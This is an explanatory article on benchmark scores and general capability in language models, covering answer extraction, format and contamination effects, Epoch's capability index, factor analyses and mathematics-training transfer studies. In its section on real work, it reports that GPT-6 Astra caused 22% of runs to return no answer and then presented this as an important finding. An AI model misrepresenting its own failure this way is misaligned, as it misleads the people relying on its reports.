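# Single benchmarks, general capability and the case for reporting many benchmarks

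## What a benchmark score measures and how one score misleads

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, the tasks are mostly questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, exam questions in law or biology, and software bugs to fix. The score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Benchmark results have influenced the field's direction for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark on which AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, a result that contributed to years of scarce funding. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, set off the boom in deep learning.

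Developers who train an existing model further also use benchmarks, testing the model before and after to decide whether the new version is better or worse. Often they run a single benchmark, or a few similar ones, but make a claim about general capability, meaning whatever common ability makes a model do well on many different tasks. The alternative is a benchmark suite, a set of benchmarks that cover different abilities and are run under the same conditions.

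### From a model's text to a number

An evaluator puts each question into a prompt, often with an instruction about how to answer, and the model writes a reply. A program called an answer extractor then finds the answer in the reply and compares it with the correct one. For coding tasks, the evaluator runs the model's code against tests. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that this percentage can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions from which they could have come. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions the benchmark's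 makers happened to pick. Generalized accuracy still covers only similar questions, so a model's generalized accuracy on school algebra doesn't show how well it summarises a contract.

### Post-training and the comparison with a base model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. All later training is called post-training, and developers use it to shape the model's behaviour or add skills. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, which makes similar answers more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints.

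To judge a training change, the developer runs the same benchmark on the changed model and its base model, then subtracts one score from the other. Here, "base model" means the model before that change, though many papers use the term only for a model with no post-training. Improvement on tasks that the training did not target is called transfer. A drop in performance is called a regression, or an alignment tax when training the model to be helpful, honest or harmless causes it.

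The subtraction is hard to do fairly, especially when the base model has had no post-training. Such a model continues text plausibly, and a plausible continuation can include a wrong answer. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test these models for reasoning, describes one that gave an incorrect option and then explained, as a textbook might, why it was incorrect. An extractor that takes only the first letter records this as a failure of reasoning. The prompt can also lower the score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that two base models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, scored much worse on mathematics when the question was in the standard chat format, which those models had not been trained to expect. When the starting score is too low, part of any later gain comes only from the model getting used to the test conditions.

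### Whether the test measures the ability

Even when a comparison is fair, the score may be a poor guide to the ability that people care about. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people need a model that can do mathematics, rather than one that passes a particular mathematics benchmark, because they want it to file taxes, price insurance or teach children.

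The widest survey of what benchmarks measure is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then used keywords, an automated screen and manual review to narrow them to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 expert reviewers used a common questionnaire to break each benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability it is meant to measure), a task that stands in for that ability and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

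The survey found weaknesses at every stage. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a special format, which can itself be hard for a model. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages depend on reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, the shares are low enough that reviewers with somewhat different judgement would be unlikely to change the overall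 finding.

Bean and colleagues call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, and say the problem arises when results on "math problems" are treated as evidence of "logical reasoning". Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, call this kind of stretch the "meaning gap" and follow one case of it through a series of small steps. The makers of Qwen3-Coder reported results on eight coding-related tasks, five of them variations on fixing reported issues in existing software, and summarized them as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company's blog then took one issue-fixing score, 67% against a rival's 54.6%, as a sign that Chinese models in general were winning.

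### Why a score can rise

A model's score can rise after training for at least five reasons. The model may have improved broadly, improved only at this family of tasks, adapted to the format of the test, or seen the test questions in training. The rise may also be chance, since a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a difference of a point or two can disappear on a second run. Several of these causes can combine. Shibaev and colleagues give nearly the same list for coding benchmarks and point out that there is no standard way to tell which cause produced a high score on the best-known one.

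A benchmark that tests one family of tasks can't distinguish broad improvement from improvement at those tasks alone. Telling them apart requires results from other benchmarks, which is the basic argument for running several. Format and prior exposure can also produce surprisingly large gains.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of format on models that others had already released. One pair consisted of Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it that had gone through RL on mathematics. Lyu gave both models 500 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark. On one of them the base model ended by stating in a sentence that the answer was B, and the RL version wrote a B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an answer. Both were right. An extractor that reads only the box marks the base model wrong. Over all 500 questions that extractor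 shows a gain from RL of 30.6 points, while one that accepts a stated answer in either form shows 9.8. Lyu writes the two gains as

g_rep = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h) and g_fix = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω),

where acc is accuracy, h is the extractor under suspicion and ω the even-handed one. The difference, g_rep − g_fix, is the format gain: here 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

Across four such pairs and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0 when the even-handed extractor was used for both models, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. When other language models read the replies instead of an extractor, the share was 77%. But on a larger pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, because that base model already used the box when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and which extractor to apply to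 each benchmark, so the 82% can't be used to correct the numbers the models' makers published.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, saw the same thing happen during training. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward that required both a correct number and the right format. After a short run, accuracy under that strict rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy ignoring format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within the margin of error. Much longer training brought a real but modest improvement, to 40.8% ignoring format. Learning a format is useful, particularly to someone whose software has to read the answers, but it is not the same as getting better at mathematics.

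If a base model has already seen the test questions, which researchers call contamination, subtracting its score from the trained model's score does not necessarily cancel the inflation. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark, and the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. The Qwen model also improves on MATH-500 when the rewards in training are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, reports a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones.

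A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about mathematics. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised, because on freshly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as still open. One rival explanation is that a quirk of the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code; another is that strong models benefit from almost any training of this kind. For someone reading a score table, which explanation is right matters less than the size of the effect. Training that taught the model no mathematics can add more than 20 points to its score on a respected benchmark.

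### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A developer trains a model further on mathematics and runs five benchmarks before and after.

| Benchmark (invented scores) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Code | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| Instruction following | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Knowledge | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Reading | 75 | 72 | −3 |
| Mean | 66.0 | 65.6 | −0.4 |

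An announcement that gives only the mathematics score reports a gain of 10 points. A critic who tests only instruction following reports a loss of 10. Someone who publishes the mean reports almost no change, though adding a second, similar mathematics benchmark to the suite would have produced a small gain. All three reports are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a false picture of the model, which has improved at mathematics and become worse at following instructions.

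The full table also narrows down the causes. A broad improvement should have raised the code and knowledge scores along with the mathematics score, which did not happen. The mathematics gain could therefore come from skill at mathematics problems, adaptation to the test's format, or exposure to its questions, but the table does not show which. It also does not explain the loss. The model may have become worse at understanding requests, or it may now put every answer in a box whether or not the user wants one. The developer would have to read the replies to find out. The changes in code and reading are small enough that they may be noise.

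Kearns argues that many measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than any single one, even if each has faults, because the faults average out. But faults average out only if they differ between benchmarks. In Lyu's data, 81% to 84% of the gain on each of the three benchmarks came from format, so a developer who ran all three through a box-reading extractor would have found that the results agreed closely, even though most of the gain was not real.

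### Two questions that sound alike

To test whether better models score higher on everything, a researcher can collect many different models and check whether those that lead on one benchmark also lead on others. There is good reason to expect that they often do. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over to many other sets of images, even though the accuracies do not. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when two language models are far apart in overall competence, a large and consistent gap on one benchmark is a reasonable shorthand for the difference.

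Finding out whether raising one of a model's scores raises the others takes an experiment in which the model is trained on one kind of task and tested on the rest. Even if models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, that does not settle the question. Pupils who are good at arithmetic also tend to be good readers, yet a month of practising long division will not do much for anyone's reading. Models that score higher on most benchmarks are usually larger and trained on more text, and both help with nearly every task. A base model and its further-trained version have the same size and initial training, so neither can explain a difference between their scores.

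## Do models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others?

For the most part, yes. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, measured how far pairs of benchmarks agree about which models are better. It used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If n models appear on both benchmarks and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

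ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If two benchmarks rank five models identically, except that first and second place are swapped and so are third and fourth, then four models differ by one place each. That gives Σd² = 4 and a Spearman correlation of ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The median across Epoch's pairs of benchmarks was slightly lower, at 0.73.

Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Pairs from the same category had a median correlation of 0.79, and pairs from different categories 0.68. So if you want to guess how models will rank on a coding benchmark, their ranking on a mathematics benchmark is nearly as good a guide as their ranking on another coding benchmark. (Epoch's summary counts 17 benchmarks and its description of the method 15, the number that Epoch AI also gives in its newsletter.)

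Some of these correlations rest on very few models, because Epoch required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any fixed order, so with five models chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs varies less by chance than the correlation for any single pair.

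Release dates are a bigger worry, and Epoch raises it too. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a general part, the same on every benchmark, and a specific part, unrelated from one benchmark to the next. The ordinary correlation between two benchmarks is then

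var(general) / (var(general) + var(specific)),

where "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the general part has a standard deviation of 15 points across models and the specific part 5, the correlation is 225/250, or 0.9. Now keep only models from the same few months, whose general parts have a standard deviation of 5. The correlation drops to 25/50, or 0.5, although the benchmarks are the same and the specific skills vary as much as before. A high correlation between benchmarks is partly a fact about which models someone chose to compare.

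### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Epoch used this agreement to build a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They had a practical problem in mind. Benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, and two models released far apart have often never faced the same one. Their equation resembles those that psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

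score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. The slope, α_b, depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

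Adding the same amount to every C and every D would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a set of common-sense puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(1.60) = 1/(1 + 0.202), or about 83%.

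GPT-5, with an estimate of 2.65, should get 93% on WinoGrande, 10 points more than GPT-4. The difference in capability between them equals nearly two years of progress by the leading models, at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate. The same difference can produce a much larger gap in scores on another benchmark. For a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts 6% for GPT-4 and 61% for GPT-5.

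To fit the equation, a program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 entries, so about four-fifths of it was empty. The method still works because some models have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks, which makes it possible to place both kinds on the same scale.

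The fit is good for something so simple. It accounts for 86% of the variance in scores, though part of that comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard, which would improve any method's predictions. Within single benchmarks, it accounts for an average of 71% of the variance for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The mean squared error is 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for deciding whether GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but it makes the fit no help to a developer who wants to know whether a training run moved a coding score by 3 points.

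Some of the equation's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic, which makes Claude, puts more effort into code, while Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, puts more into images.

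Ho and colleagues also compared the index with a measure from outside the 38 benchmarks, METR's "time horizon". This is an estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the index on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few single benchmarks beat the index, but each had data for 13 models or fewer, and a line through so few points can easily fit well by luck. This is decent evidence that a combination of benchmarks predicts performance elsewhere better than a typical single benchmark does. Like the correlations, this evidence is weakened because newer models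 have both higher capability estimates and longer time horizons.

The public version of the index uses a new scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Do developers' favourite benchmarks inflate the scores?

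Benchmarks might also agree because developers train for the ones they advertise. To test this, Ho and colleagues labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it, then compared 9 optimized-for benchmarks with 10 others. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups about equally hard. They fitted the equation to each group separately, which gave two capability estimates for every model. The estimate from the optimized-for benchmarks was on average 0.12 units higher, which is between two and three months of progress at the rate they estimate.

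They tested whether chance could explain the gap by dividing the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each choice of the benchmark that anchors the scale, and counting how often the random groups produced a gap at least as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. A random division therefore produces a gap this large about one time in five, which is too often to call the result significant.

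Developers may still be gaming benchmarks. The gap is in the direction that gaming would produce, nineteen benchmarks are not many, and Ho and colleagues did not calculate how big a gap their test could reliably detect. They also avoided collecting results from systems heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as software built around a model to do well on SWE-bench Verified, so the data left out some of the systems most likely to show gaming. And a published score is a crude sign of optimisation, because a developer can train for a benchmark without advertising the result. The test does make it unlikely that most models' scores are hugely inflated on the advertised benchmarks alone, but smaller or more selective gaming could easily have gone undetected. In its notes on the index, Epoch mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise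 for benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

### What is left after general capability

The equation assumes that one number per model is enough. Analysts can check that assumption with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising large tables. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its benchmark scores. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. No component would stand out if the benchmarks had nothing in common, but if they all measured one ability plus noise, the first component would capture nearly all of the variation that wasn't noise.

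Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the data behind the index captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on this component is good at most things. The weights were 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock mathematics olympiad exam, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

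The second component had positive weights on benchmarks in which a model does office work, operates a computer or builds a factory in a video game. It had negative weights on benchmarks that test understanding video, predicting simple physics from pictures, and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch's analyst interpreted a high score as meaning that a model is good at agentic tasks, in which it carries out a series of actions, and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said the pattern matched Claude. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

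Epoch compared each component with those the same analysis finds in random data. The first was far larger, the second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The analysis needed a complete table, so Epoch filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which probably makes models look a little more regular than they are. The second component is still worth taking seriously because it fits what was already known about Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

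### One factor or several

Researchers outside Epoch have asked the same question using factor analysis, a related technique that looks for hidden abilities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. A benchmark that depends heavily on a factor has a high "loading" on it. Factor analysis goes back to Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a general factor, g, underlies people's results on different mental tests.

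Studies of language models have reached different answers. In an early study reviewed by Kearns, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in a sample of 591 models, with an average loading of 0.81. Their statistical model also had a second factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

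These results conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell's three factors were correlated. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. When abilities are correlated in this way, an analyst can describe the data as three related factors or as one general factor with some specialised ones beneath it, and the choice depends partly on the method. Comprehension also had a correlation of 0.70 with model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Some of what looks like a common ability may therefore just reflect differences in model size.

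More recent studies mostly find one dominant factor, but they disagree about its size and meaning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. The paper treats this as evidence of general capability and also as a fault in current testing, because so many benchmarks measure the same thing. If nearly every popular benchmark is some kind of hard exam, a single factor shows that models good at one hard exam are good at others, but it is much weaker evidence about abilities those benchmarks don't test.

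*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an even larger first component, with 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. But HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, are a striking exception, with a correlation of just 0.04. The paper suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. That may be right, but the correlation could also be low because most of the models tested on MMLU-Pro were recent ones that already did very well on HumanEval, leaving little variation to correlate. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks in the component analysis, so the 90% figure does not reflect its low correlation with HumanEval.

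Creativity may be another partial exception. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gave 83 models creative tasks in six domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. Since general capability might explain this, the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the factor remained. Results were similar when they repeated the analysis on 500 random samples of 60 models, and when they left out the story-writing tasks. So creative tasks seem to share something that a reasoning score doesn't capture. It is harder to say how separate this is from general capability, because a single measure of reasoning only partly measures general capability.

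### Two explanations for the agreement

If the dominant factor is real, it could arise in two ways, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising that ability makes the model better at all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and improving each one takes its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

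Benchmark tables look almost the same whether models have general capability or only narrow skills, and the history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go-playing program, was better than any human at go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary text from the web and overtook specialised programs on a range of language tasks.

Epoch counts the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch thinks developers' spending is stronger evidence. Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, and much of that money would be wasted if skill at one task spread readily to all the others. But Epoch acknowledges that the specialised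 data could also be producing broad improvement.

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether general capability predicts the scores. A strong correlation would favour the deep explanation, because nobody would have done the separate work that the contingent one requires. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual, because developers keep their training data secret. The benchmarks that become well known may also exaggerate how often general capability fails to carry over, because people pay more attention to a new benchmark when the best models do badly on it. Training experiments avoid the problem of secret training data, because the experimenter knows exactly what was added.

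A person choosing a model may not need to know which explanation is right. If developers keep improving everything together, a high score on one benchmark will keep predicting high scores on the others. The explanation matters more to a developer who has trained a model on one subject and tested it only on that subject. In a deep world, a gain on that test suggests that the model has improved at other subjects too. In a contingent world, according to Epoch, developers have to work for every point of improvement, so the gain may not extend to other subjects.

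### Leading models in late 2026

Agreement between benchmarks is weakest among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones buyers are choosing between. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering version, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. The two versions share a scale, so a software score of 167 means that the model does as well on software benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 167 overall. The overall ranking would have slightly misled someone choosing a model to write code.

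The choice of benchmarks can also change how close a model appears to be to the leaders. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 on the Epoch index, level with Fable 5.1 (whose own score had risen by then) and just behind the leaders. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, released a new version of its own composite, the Intelligence Index. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on it, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the best of which scored 58. The two scales are not comparable point for point, but the Intelligence Index gave less reason to think that Google had almost caught up.

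The Intelligence Index also shows how an average can hide a large difference. One of its components is a test of factual knowledge that records how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are evidently separate skills, even on the same questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate at 59%, though the model had more factual knowledge than any other the firm had tested except Claude Fable 5.2.

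Artificial Analysis gives the second skill, not guessing, only 5% of the weight in its index. Two hypothetical models, A and B, could score 60 and 59 on the index even if A guesses 10% of the time when it doesn't know an answer and B guesses 50% of the time. For a law firm or a hospital, that could easily be the most important difference between them. If the index simply subtracts the guessing rate from 100, this 40-point gap gives A 2 points relative to B, so B would be slightly ahead without that component.

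Epoch has also compared its index with real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on the grading sheet, and a person would have to revise any work that scored below 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65% each, much as their close scores on the index would suggest.

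The failures were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information. Most benchmarks have fixed questions and answer keys, so models have little opportunity to make mistakes like these.

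The newer versions of both models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard. An employer can use the index to see which models are ahead of the others, but not whether any of them is good enough to do the job unsupervised.

### From many models to one model in training

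None of these comparisons follows a single model through a known change in its training. The closest is a comparison of successive versions. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on a benchmark that asks questions about software code, because it more often left out key facts. GPT-6.2 Astra rose 5 points on the same index but did not improve on a separate index for coding agents. Sol's results show that a new version can improve overall and still get much worse on one benchmark. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between versions, so they can't tell from these cases which training caused which effect.

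The invented model of scores from earlier, with a general part and a specific part, helps to explain how this fits with high correlations. When researchers compare 179 models, the general part varies enormously from one to the next, and that variation produces the correlation. When a developer trains one model further, the change in its score is

change in score = change in general part + change in specific part,

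and nothing in the first comparison fixes how much of the change is general. A training run could add 10 points to the specific part for mathematics and leave everything else alone. Put the new model into the table with the other 179, and the correlations would barely move.

The equation behind Epoch's index illustrates the risk. Suppose a model goes from 60% to 70% on a mathematics benchmark with a slope of 2, and someone estimates its change in capability from that benchmark alone. The inverse of σ is ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives 0.405 for 60% and 0.847 for 70%. Dividing the difference by the slope gives a gain of 0.22 units, nearly five months of progress at the frontier, and the equation then predicts higher scores on every other benchmark. Those predictions may be about right if the training improved the model broadly, but they are all wrong if it improved only mathematics, a possibility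 the equation has no term for.

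## Experiments that train on mathematics and test other skills

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether a gain is general or specific, because a program can check the answers and the questions have little in common with tests of reading or following instructions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested over 20 released reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They then trained two versions of one base model on mathematics, one with SFT and one with RL, and tested both on the same benchmarks.

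The twelve benchmarks were in three groups. The mathematics group had MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. The "other reasoning" group covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exams for healthcare specialists (HEAD-QA). The "non-reasoning" group had CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event lasts), IFEval (over 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check) and HaluEval (telling factual content from made-up content).

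### The released models

Some of the released models had improved at mathematics but become much worse at other skills. An SFT reasoning version of Mistral-Small-24B went from 8.3 to 63.7 on the 2024 AIME and from 81.8 to 24.7 on IFEval. In the summary figures that Huan and colleagues published for 15 trained models, average non-reasoning scores fell for all nine SFT models and rose for five of the six RL models, relative to their starting models.

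The two sets of models also differed in their starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models, but none of the RL models, started from "Instruct" versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so the SFT models had more of that skill to lose. Qwen2.5-7B scores 47.4 on IFEval without instruction training and 80.0 with it. An RL model that starts from the version without it can't lose that gain. OpenThinker2-7B, which was made from the Instruct version by SFT, scores 47.7, so it lost nearly all of that gain.

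Both SFT and RL models included exceptions. LIMO-32B, an SFT model, gained 40 points on the 2024 AIME and lost only 3.2 on IFEval, while DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, gained 46.3 and lost 24.0.

### One base model, two kinds of training

In their controlled study, Huan and colleagues removed the difference in starting points by training every model from Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the smaller model learned to imitate those with correct final answers. The researchers did this twice, once with the larger model's long reasoning switched on and once with it off. For RL, the smaller model wrote 16 answers to each problem and received a reward for the correct ones, with no example solutions.

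| Benchmark | Base | SFT with reasoning | SFT without reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
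| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

On the 2024 AIME, the SFT model with reasoning and the RL model are 3.7 points apart, or about one problem out of 30. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, they are 27.7 points apart. A developer who ran only the AIME would have thought the two models nearly equivalent and missed that one had become much worse at following instructions.

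Even in mathematics, both SFT models improved on only three of the four benchmarks and got worse on OlympiadBench. The RL model improved on all twelve benchmarks, though its gain of 0.8 on IFEval is too small to be meaningful.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a Transferability Index, which compares the change in another group of benchmarks with the change in mathematics. For a group g containing n benchmarks, the average relative gain is

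ΔR_g = (1/n) Σ (new score − base score) / base score,

and the index is

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math.

For the SFT model with reasoning, the relative changes in mathematics are +300%, +298%, +41% and −10%, an average of +157%. On the non-reasoning benchmarks they are −83%, −44%, −39% and −94%, an average of −65%. Dividing −65 by 157 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of −41, the published value.

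A single benchmark distorts the same calculation for "other reasoning". The changes are +31% on GPQA Diamond, −26% on LiveCodeBench, +541% on ACPBench and −7% on HEAD-QA. The model got worse on two of the four benchmarks, yet the average change is +135% and the index is 86, which suggests excellent transfer. Without ACPBench the index is slightly below zero. ACPBench dominates the average because the base model scored only 10.7 on it. That score is doubtful, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3 for the same base model on ACPBench. The low score probably had more to do with the test conditions than with the model's ability to plan.

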